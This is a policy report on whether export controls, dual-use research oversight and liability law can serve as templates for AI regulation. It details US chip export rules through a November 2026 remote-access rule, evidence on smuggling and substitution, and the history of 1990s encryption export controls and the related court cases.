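# Export controls, dual-use rules and liability law as models for regulating advanced AI

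## What are these legal instruments, and when can one serve as a template for AI?

Governments use export controls, dual-use rules and liability law to regulate technologies that are valuable but can also do serious harm. An export control requires a government licence before anyone sends an item abroad or releases it to a foreign person. Dual-use rules govern goods or research that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Liability law makes those who cause harm pay for it. Lawmakers designed all three for other things, such as weapons parts, pathogens and cars. Some officials, scholars and campaigners now treat them as templates for regulating advanced AI, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Demand for templates is considerable. State lawmakers in the United States introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according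 to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for policymakers.

### A machine tool, an experiment and a set of brakes

Suppose an American company wants to sell a five-axis milling machine to a factory abroad. The machine can shape turbine blades for a power station as well as parts for missiles. The company looks it up on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and a technical description. For milling machines, the description specifies features such as the number of axes and the precision of movement. If the entry and the destination together require a licence, the company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs these controls, and declares who the buyer is and what the buyer will make. BIS then approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions.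 It does this under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), with authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

BIS also has powers beyond the list. An end-use control requires a licence because of what an item is for or who will use it. The broadest kind, a catch-all control, covers unlisted items when the exporter knows of a prohibited use such as weapons development. BIS can also send one company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public rulemaking. An export can also take place inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its Ohio plant, it makes a "deemed export" to that engineer's home country.

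The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) defines "dual-use" items as those that have civilian applications and also military, terrorism, weapons-of-mass-destruction or law-enforcement-related applications (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The State Department regulates weapons themselves under a separate statute.

Biologists use "dual-use" differently from trade regulators, to describe research whose findings could help or harm people. For example, a virologist might plan to alter an influenza virus to learn which mutations would let it spread between mammals. The findings could help vaccine makers, but also someone who wanted to start an epidemic. Before the work begins, a university committee weighs the benefit against the danger and may ask for tighter containment or a safer method, and the funder can withhold the money. Trade lists govern the transfer of a thing to a recipient, while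 research oversight governs whether and how people do the research, even if nothing is sold or leaves the country. Someone who calls for "dual-use rules for AI" may therefore want a licence requirement for sending a finished model abroad, or a review before anyone trains it.

In the third case, a driver's brakes fail, she is injured when she hits a wall, and she sues the manufacturer. If she sues in negligence, she has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Product liability, which makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from defective products, focuses instead on whether a defect in the brakes caused the crash. Under strict liability, which some scholars propose for AI, a defendant pays whether or not it was careful. Damages compensate the driver, and the prospect of more suits gives the manufacturer a reason to test its brakes more thoroughly.

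### Permission beforehand, payment afterwards

Licensing and laboratory review take place before any harm occurs, while a lawsuit follows it. Curl and Rozenshtein put the choice between acting before or after harm first among seven factors that should shape an AI law, and they warn that the factors often conflict.

The timing also determines who is disadvantaged by doubt. The exporter cannot ship a machine that needs a licence until BIS agrees, so missing information and slow decisions count against the exporter. The virologist, too, has to satisfy the reviewers. By contrast, the manufacturer sold its brakes without needing a court's approval. The driver has to prove that, more likely than not, the brakes were defective and the defect injured her, and she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

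Medicines face a heavier burden of proof than any of these. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, wants AI companies to face the same burden. Financial Express reported in October 2026, in *‘Same as pharma’*, that he had said in a podcast that a drug maker has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before release and that this "seems like the very least we should have for AI". Safety researchers call this principle "affirmative safety", meaning that the developer has to demonstrate that certain risks stay below thresholds fixed in advance. An export licence is a weaker check. BIS judges the buyer and the use, so it can approve a dangerous machine for a trusted customer, and a company that sells only to domestic customers never has to apply.

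The argument for requiring permission in advance is strongest for harms too large for anyone to compensate. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues from corporate law that liability insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds all assume a company can pay for the harm later, and that no company could pay for a catastrophe. It therefore calls for licensing, independent tests and a legal power to halt the activity. This argument does not extend to the many smaller harms. For those, a lawsuit has an advantage over a licence because no official has to foresee the accident.

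### What there is to control in a model

An AI company trains a model by running very large amounts of data through specialised chips. The total amount of calculation is called training compute. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell API access, which lets customers send requests over the internet and receive only the model's answers. A provider can cut off an API customer but cannot recall weights that strangers have copied. A regulator could therefore regulate several things, including chips, which are goods like the milling machine, and weights, which are a file.

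### How a comparison turns into a policy

Many proposals for AI law start from an analogy. In *Regulatory Analogies, LLMs, and Generative AI*, Ellen Goodman considers four, comparing AI to a nuclear weapon, a consumer product, a medicine and environmental pollution. She expects lawmakers to borrow from many precedents without committing to one. The choice of analogy matters because people who favour different analogies ask for different laws.

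In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, the former diplomat Ivo Daalder points out that no private company may build, own or sell a nuclear weapon, and he wants governments to control AI as they control nuclear technology. But a nuclear precedent can also support industry self-regulation. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion article by an adviser to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, proposes that institute as the model. Reactor companies founded it after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and their experts inspect one another's plants. The article concedes that such schemes depend on companies fearing that government will otherwise step in.

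Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Much of that literature finds that nuclear institutions do not transfer to AI. Inspectors can monitor fissile material far more easily than fast-changing software, private companies lead in AI where states led in nuclear technology, and governments do not share a view of AI's dangers as they did of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz still defends the comparison because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, warnings about what failed, and precedent for proposals that would otherwise sound extreme. This is a fair defence of the analogy as an aid to thought, but it gives little support for copying a nuclear statute.

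In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that officials were studying an order under which developers could release risky models only after they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg Government reported in *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). But the draft order was voluntary for developers, and President Trump cancelled it an hour before the signing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump abandons FDA for AI proposal*. That June the administration instead used export control powers on two Anthropic models, as the Cato Institute (2026) recounts.

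In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares current AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and similarly asks for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. He adds that powerful AI could come to resemble nuclear materials and need far stricter oversight, as Goel notes in *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants AI regulated like aviation and pharma*. This implies that the right comparison could change as AI becomes more powerful. Critics of the medicines analogy object mainly to the difference in timescales. The analyst Alan Al-Qareh told Sky News Arabia, in *An "FDA" for AI: Is the Idea Workable?*, that a drug takes ten years to reach patients while a model is out of date in six months. He would have companies buy insurance and answer directly for the damage they cause.

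People who see AI as a product or a tool favor safety standards and lawsuits. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) connects the tool view with liability after the event and sector-by-sector rules, and argues that this view misses systems whose effects no one can fully attribute to a single person. An interview in AEI's *Regulating AI* attributes the difficulty to the supply chain, where upstream software may come from open-source projects and downstream developers may use the model in ways nobody planned. Tech Policy Press' *Generative AI is neither too unprecedented nor too new to regulate* argues instead that technology companies cite complexity and breadth to escape product liability. Both views can be right, since a long supply chain is a real obstacle for claimants that defendants can also use to avoid liability.

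Pollution is the loosest of the four comparisons. Nerlich (2024) collects comparisons in which AI contaminates human knowledge, including an "oil spill" into the information ecosystem, and an essay in Just Security likens AI to plastics and calls for regulation that buys time. The pollution comparison suits harm that is spread thinly over many people, which is also the kind that individual lawsuits handle worst.

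*AI is Like…* (Maas, 2023) is the fullest study of such comparisons. It catalogues 55 of them and traces how they affect policy, from what engineers build to how judges read a statute. In one of its examples, if a court likens a chatbot to a search engine, the company may get some of the protection from liability that US law gives online services for other people's content. If the court instead treats the chatbot as a creator of content, the company is responsible for what it produces. Maas also criticizes the "product" frame for leaving out risks that arise during development. He warns against using an analogy without noticing that others are available or that it hides an important trait, but he does not call for abandoning analogies.

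A 2011 experiment cited by Maas suggests that metaphors have a modest effect on people's policy preferences. Participants read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus". The virus version drew more support for public-health measures, but a majority still preferred law and order. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (Windows on Theory, 2023) is sceptical of all such comparisons because modern AI is new and people do not yet understand it well enough to make them.

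*Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, written by Michael Frank in 2023 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, draws on the record of earlier regulation. Its lessons on liability and information sharing are more relevant here than those on online speech and competition law. Frank argues that AI will face the liability gaps that remain for software. Licence agreements and private settlements resolve most software disputes but leave physical injury and negligence largely unaddressed. He quotes two legal scholars who found no court that had held a failure to write reasonably secure software to be professional negligence. He also cites the first US case in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, where prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel and not Uber. That decision concerned criminal charges, so it is limited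 evidence of what a civil court would have awarded. On information sharing, Frank notes that many companies joined a federal programme for sharing cyber threats but few shared anything useful, whereas airlines and manufacturers do report incidents through an independent body that keeps them anonymous. The study is short, but its method is sound because it examines how laws performed and why.

### Six conditions

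Each step in licensing or a lawsuit depends on facts about the technology. Six of these facts largely determine whether either instrument can serve as a template for AI.

| Condition | Export control | Research oversight | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators can define and measure the controlled thing | Needed for list entries, less for catch-all controls | Needed, to pick out the work for review | Needed only loosely |
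| It passes through few hands | Needed | Needed: few funders or institutions | Not needed, but helps with tracing |
| Someone can know its recipients and uses | Needed, above all for end-use controls | Needed in part: reviewers must foresee misuse | Not needed in advance |
| No equivalent is available elsewhere | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| The victim can trace the harm to a defendant | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
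| The defendant can pay | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

A customs officer can count a milling machine's axes, which helps indicate what the machine can make. It is doubtful that technical measurements of an AI model are as informative. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, observe that a general-purpose model has no single task, so regulators rely instead on technical properties such as compute and model size. These are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm. A court applying liability law has less need for a technical threshold, because it judges one product and one injury after the event.

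A control is enforceable when there are only a handful of sellers, because an agency cannot watch a million of them. Hatz reports the argument that advanced chips, unlike data and algorithms, meet this condition because they are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. According to the same literature, however, the release of trained weights has no nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

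The exporter of the milling machine states on the licence form who will receive it and how it will be used. A model's developer may not know either. Wang, Barocas and colleagues point out that others can adapt a finished model without knowing how its developers built it, and that the developers need not know what those adapting it intend. A catch-all control removes the need for a precise list entry, but it makes knowledge of recipients and uses more important.

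If a foreign factory can buy an equally good machine from another country, refusing an export licence leaves the danger in place and the American seller loses a sale. Congress addressed this in ECRA, which, as Cremean sets out, requires regulators controlling an emerging technology to consider its development in foreign countries, the control's effect on development at home, and how well the control limits the technology's spread abroad. Likewise, when a funder refuses an experiment, a laboratory in another country may already be doing it. The brake manufacturer, by contrast, owes damages for its own brakes even if every rival sells the same design.

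Liability depends on the last two conditions instead. The driver knows whose brakes failed, but someone harmed by an AI system may face a model developer, a company that adapted the model, another that sold the service and a user who misused it, each with reason to blame the others. Victims also can't collect more than the defendant's assets and insurance will cover. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. A company with $10 billion that runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of harm imposes an expected loss of $10 billion on other people, but without insurance its own expected payment is at most $100 million.

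## How well have export controls worked on AI chips?

Chips are the part of AI best suited to export control because they are countable goods that only a few firms make. Nvidia and AMD design most of the advanced chips used outside China, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces nearly all of those. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Since October 2022, BIS has used this dependence on chips to limit what Chinese companies can do in AI.

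### From a chip's specifications to a licence

BIS identifies an advanced chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The rate is doubled because each operation combines a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,832. The main entry for advanced chips, ECCN 3A090.a, starts at a TPP of 4,800, though it also covers some weaker chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area.

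Suppose an American supplier wants to send 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Malaysia in December 2026. It first classifies the chips under 3A090, or the servers containing them under 4A090. Shipments to Malaysia have needed a licence since November, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. If the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations), the shipment needs a licence wherever it is going. The supplier must also check who will use the chips, because renting a lot of computing power to Chinese companies triggers a separate requirement.

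If any of these checks shows that the shipment needs a licence, the supplier applies for one, and BIS's review policy often decides the outcome. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to. Case-by-case review has no default answer. BIS uses it for Malaysia and considers national security, the quality of Malaysia's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

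Many of these chips never enter the United States, so BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule. If a factory in Taiwan uses US technology, US design software or US-designed equipment to make a chip, BIS can treat the chip as a direct product of that technology and require a licence to ship it from Taiwan to a third country. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* (2024) stresses that the rule can cover a chip with no American parts. An older "de minimis" rule covers foreign goods only if US content makes up at least 25 per cent of them, or 10 per cent for sanctioned destinations, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* (2024) sets out.

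The foreign direct product rule works because chipmakers cannot easily do without American design software and machines. Foreign factories would have little reason to obey the same rule from a country that supplied nothing essential to the industry.

### Four years of revisions

The first controls, issued on 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded thresholds for both computing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower interconnects, and legally sold them to China.

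In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test and added one for performance density (TPP divided by chip area). It also extended licensing to 43 countries because Chinese buyers were obtaining chips through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,370 and fast memory. The A800, H800 and H20 all show that manufacturers can get around numerical thresholds by designing products to fall just below them. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and to more chipmaking equipment.

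The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, was far more ambitious. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions for some destinations. Companies in the United States and 18 allied countries could buy unlimited quantities, while arms-embargoed countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, and could get up to twice that by giving the US government security commitments, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). A single buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that large cloud companies could get one approval for data centres around the world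 if they kept at least 75 per cent of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries. The rule also covered some model weights.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. BIS did not formally remove the rule for another 18 months, and in the meantime companies were unsure which older requirements survived. In May 2026 BIS had to confirm that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences, as they had since November 2023. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to the rule's rollback.

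A second gap was in chip manufacturing. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule makes manufacturers such as TSMC presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, which stops Chinese companies from ordering such chips through front companies. In *Moolenaar AI Chipmaker End User Restrictions Undermined by Loopholes*, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China warned that the May 2025 announcement had left it unclear whether the rule still applied to manufacturers. A letter to BIS published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) said in July that one such loophole was still open, citing reports that an unknown number of advanced chips might be reaching Beijing through it.

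Policy on direct sales to China also reversed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 there. In July Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. In January 2026 BIS went much further and replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS (2026) gave Nvidia's H200 as an example of such a chip. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than six times that of the H20.

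The January rule set conditions, including testing in the United States, checks on customers and a cap on sales to China of half the volume sold to American customers. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government simultaneously raised tariffs on chips with the same performance. The rule change makes it harder to judge the controls by their original aim. An approved H200 sale is a setback if the aim is to deny China computing power, but a success if the aim is to earn revenue and keep Chinese developers using American chips.

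### The November 2026 rule

While Washington argued about sales, Chinese companies that could not buy an H100 could rent time on one in Malaysia. BIS issued an interim final rule to restrict this, which took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS's announcement (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the announcement's unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

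The central provision, section 744.24, is an end-use control. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. Press reports rounded this to about 750. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* calculates that for Nvidia's newer chips, 334 B200s or 223 B300s are enough.

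These numbers are small by AI standards. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. That cluster has a total of about 32 million TPP, almost three times the threshold.

The threshold covers the combined capacity of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work and resources as a single system. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by spreading one cluster over several buildings. The rule also applies to chips already in place. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 500 H100s, or 7.9 million TPP, to one Chinese company and later rents another 300 to a second. The second rental brings the total to 12.7 million TPP, which is over the threshold. The operator now needs a licence, even though no chips have moved, because BIS counts the change of use as a transfer within the country.

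Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence or face future restrictions. The deadline may be hard to apply, since Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for it.

Suppliers have to do much of the checking. Under the regulations, "knowledge" of a prohibited use includes awareness that one is highly probable. BIS expects a chip seller to obtain the data centre's records of its customers and their owners. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller first resolves the doubt. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule can also cover a customer outside China that trains models for a Chinese company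 or supplies models to one.

This is a demanding way to find out who receives the chips and how they use them. It gives data centres a reason to keep honest records, because they may be refused chips otherwise. But a seller in California has limited means of checking what a data centre in Johor reports about its tenants.

Section 744.24 lets a data centre provide any amount of computing power for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks videos or products, if the exporter reports it. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* points out that the section also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent computing power from a data centre in Virginia on a scale that would require a licence in Malaysia. An operator with several unlinked sites can also stay below the threshold at each one.

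In addition to the end-use control, BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion to prohibited users. Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that officials can add more countries.

Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, whereas Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), WilmerHale and others count only five countries. The difference comes from an earlier rule. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) reports that in July 2026 BIS moved the Emirates into a country group for close partners but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips, except for recipients such as government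 agencies and approved companies. Holland & Knight describes the same exception for approved recipients. The Emirates therefore remain under a licence requirement that predates November, while the other five countries are newly added.

The rule also tightens the foundry controls. Manufacturers now have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip isn't a data-centre chip, and they need a licence to transfer controlled chips for a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. Designers headquartered in Israel, though it is a friendly country, cannot qualify as "authorised", so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those without separate approval. The rule removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

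### Is renting out computing power an export?

For years BIS held that providing computing capacity through the cloud was outside the export regulations. It said so in a 2009 advisory opinion and confirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The customer sends in data and gets results back, while the chip stays where it is.

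The November rule is meant to avoid this problem by attaching the licence to the hardware. This is a fairly ordinary use of the law for new shipments, since end-use controls have always depended on how a machine will be used after it arrives. The legal case is weaker for chips that a foreign operator already owns, because only the customer changes and the requirement comes close to licensing the rental itself. WilmerHale doubts that ECRA gives BIS the authority for every part of the rule.

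BIS's conduct supports that doubt. It had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would expand ECRA to cover remote access through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule, and it will lapse if the outgoing Congress does not enact it. The request makes BIS's present confidence in its authority harder to accept, though it does not prove that BIS lacked authority, since the agency may only have wanted to remove uncertainty about a power it already had.

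BIS's account of what its rules already required is even more contentious. Since 2023 the regulations have required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. BIS now says that this requirement always covered a data centre where such a company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the computing power, and it asks companies that violated it to report themselves. On this reading, some rentals that the industry regarded as lawful have been illegal for three years.

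The agency's May 2025 guidance fits this reading poorly. In it, BIS warned that supplying chips to data centres that trained models for Chinese companies raised a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). If renting most of a data centre to a Chinese company already required a licence, BIS would probably have said so plainly. A court may not settle the question soon, because ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from most of the usual judicial review of agency action.

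### Leaks, delay and substitution

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, so the evidence on their effect is indirect. Smuggling is the most obvious failure to look for. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, estimates from public evidence that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide that smuggling could be anything from a nuisance to a problem that undermines the policy.

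Other evidence casts doubt on the lowest figures. The Financial Times reported in July 2025, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in three months. In December 2025 the Justice Department described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 5,000 chips at a rough price of $30,000 each. Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that is caught, so they can establish only a minimum.

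BIS has few people to stop this trade. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal year 2024 and about $235 million for 2026, which has to cover controls on all dual-use exports, from machine tools to chemicals. In early 2025 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. The November rule adds monthly reports, applications from foreign data centres and customer records to the agency's work. Suppliers do the first round of checks, which saves BIS effort, but it still has to find the suppliers who check badly.

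Chinese companies' legal rental of chips abroad may have mattered as much as smuggling. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened, and it attributes much of this to data centres serving Chinese customers. The trade figures do not show who used the chips, and these countries also have their own customers. Still, the timing fits Chinese companies turning to countries where they could use the chips legally.

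The same pattern also suggests that the controls had some effect, since companies with all the chips they needed at home would have less reason to rent them abroad. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Chinese executives have little obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of American controls, except perhaps to argue for lifting them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers and finds about 75 per cent of their total performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The dataset includes perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity. It counts machines by location, so it doesn't capture rentals abroad, and it misses any clusters that owners hide. American companies also spend more on chips, which would produce a gap even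 without controls.

Both critics and supporters of the controls can cite DeepSeek's V3 model. DeepSeek trained this strong model on a modest number of H800s, which critics take as proof that engineers can work around a shortage. But Nvidia designed the H800 to fit under the 2022 thresholds, and BIS restricted it a year later. V3 is therefore better evidence of the gap in the first rule than of what Chinese developers could do with no advanced American chips.

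Critics also argue that the controls push China to build its own industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025 and said that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent. He has a commercial interest, but a protected market does help Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei win customers and revenue that Nvidia would otherwise have. Beijing has also encouraged the shift. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that the authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, shortly after Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip again.

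Substitution has been slower than this argument implies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If Grunewald and Fist's median is roughly right, smugglers alone brought in 70 per cent as many in 2024, and many of those were probably better than Huawei's. Huawei's difficulty is partly due to controls on chipmaking equipment, which restrict the machines Chinese factories would need to catch up. China also made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, seven years before the first AI chip controls, so not all of its investment is a response to them.

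This history weakens the case for selling H200s to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If Beijing intends to replace American chips regardless, the sales give Chinese companies more computing power while domestic chips are scarcest, and those companies may still switch to Huawei later.

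## What happened when software was put under export control?

Software is harder to control than chips because each smuggled chip has to be physically moved, while a single copy of a program sent abroad can supply everyone who wants it. The United States has nevertheless put software under export control several times. Three of those attempts are relevant to AI: encryption in the 1990s, tools for breaking into computers from 2013, and software for analysing satellite images in 2020.

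### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades after the Second World War, almost all its buyers were governments, and the State Department controlled it as a munition. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain why this suited ordinary business badly. Each licence named a product and a customer, approval could take months, and software makers who sold through shops often didn't know who the final buyers were. The munitions law also took no account of foreign availability, so the State Department could refuse a licence for something the customer could buy elsewhere. Both writers worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in looser rules.

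As computers began to exchange commercial data, officials needed to distinguish military from civilian encryption, and they did so by key length. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so someone trying every key would have to test up to about 1.1 trillion at 40 bits and 65,536 times as many at 56 bits. In 1992 the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, agreed with the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security on quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. At the time, a personal computer could crack a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a month.

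The export limit was based on key length, which was easy to measure but unrelated to who would use the software. The same encryption protects a billion-dollar bank transfer and a top-secret message equally well. The limit was also soon outdated. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Two months later the government allowed exports of most 56-bit products, but by then customers wanted 128-bit encryption.

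In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. But many of the old conditions remained, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, and Commerce could still restrict exports without considering whether similar products were available abroad. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. The government dropped that demand in 1998.

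Philip Zimmermann showed how little the export rules constrained a determined individual. He wrote PGP, an email encryption program with keys far longer than the rules allowed, and it spread over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated him for more than a year, but the case ended without charges or an explanation. MIT Press had meanwhile published the program's code as a book, in a typeface designed for scanning, and the government did not object. Diffie and Landau suspect that the book helped end the case.

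### Source code in court

Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages. Source code is the text that programmers write and read, and a compiler turns it into object code, the binary instructions that a computer runs. When Bernstein asked whether he could publish his work, the State Department told him that he needed a licence for the code, an explanation of it in English and his academic paper. The department dropped its claim about the paper after he sued.

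In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a divided three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code also makes a computer do something, but the majority held that expression is still protected when it has a function. A requirement to get a licence before publishing is a "prior restraint", which courts accept only with clear standards and safeguards. The export regulations let officials refuse whatever they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, set no deadline once an application reached the President, and barred review by a court.

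The judges expressed no view on object code, and their ruling never became binding precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, then dismissed the case in April 2000 after the regulations changed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

That same month, another appeals court decided the case of Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department had told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook freely but would need a licence for the electronic version if it contained controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left regulators more room to restrict its export. The court said that national security can outweigh the interest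 in free speech if the government shows that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it directly and materially. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules passed this test.

### Why the government gave way

In January 2000, *Revisions to Encryption Items*, a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), ended most of the restrictions. After a technical review, companies could export encryption of any key length to private buyers, except those in the seven countries that the US government listed as supporters of terrorism and other sanctioned parties. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence unless the product was retail. Anyone could post open source encryption code online if they sent the agency a copy or the web address.

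Free-speech law best explains the last of these changes, because Bernstein and Junger had sued over source code. It explains the others poorly, because companies sold their products as object code, on which the Ninth Circuit had taken no position. The rulings may still have sped up the decision. Diffie and Landau write that officials feared the Supreme Court would strike down the controls, though Diffie may not be a neutral source, since he had joined a brief supporting Bernstein.

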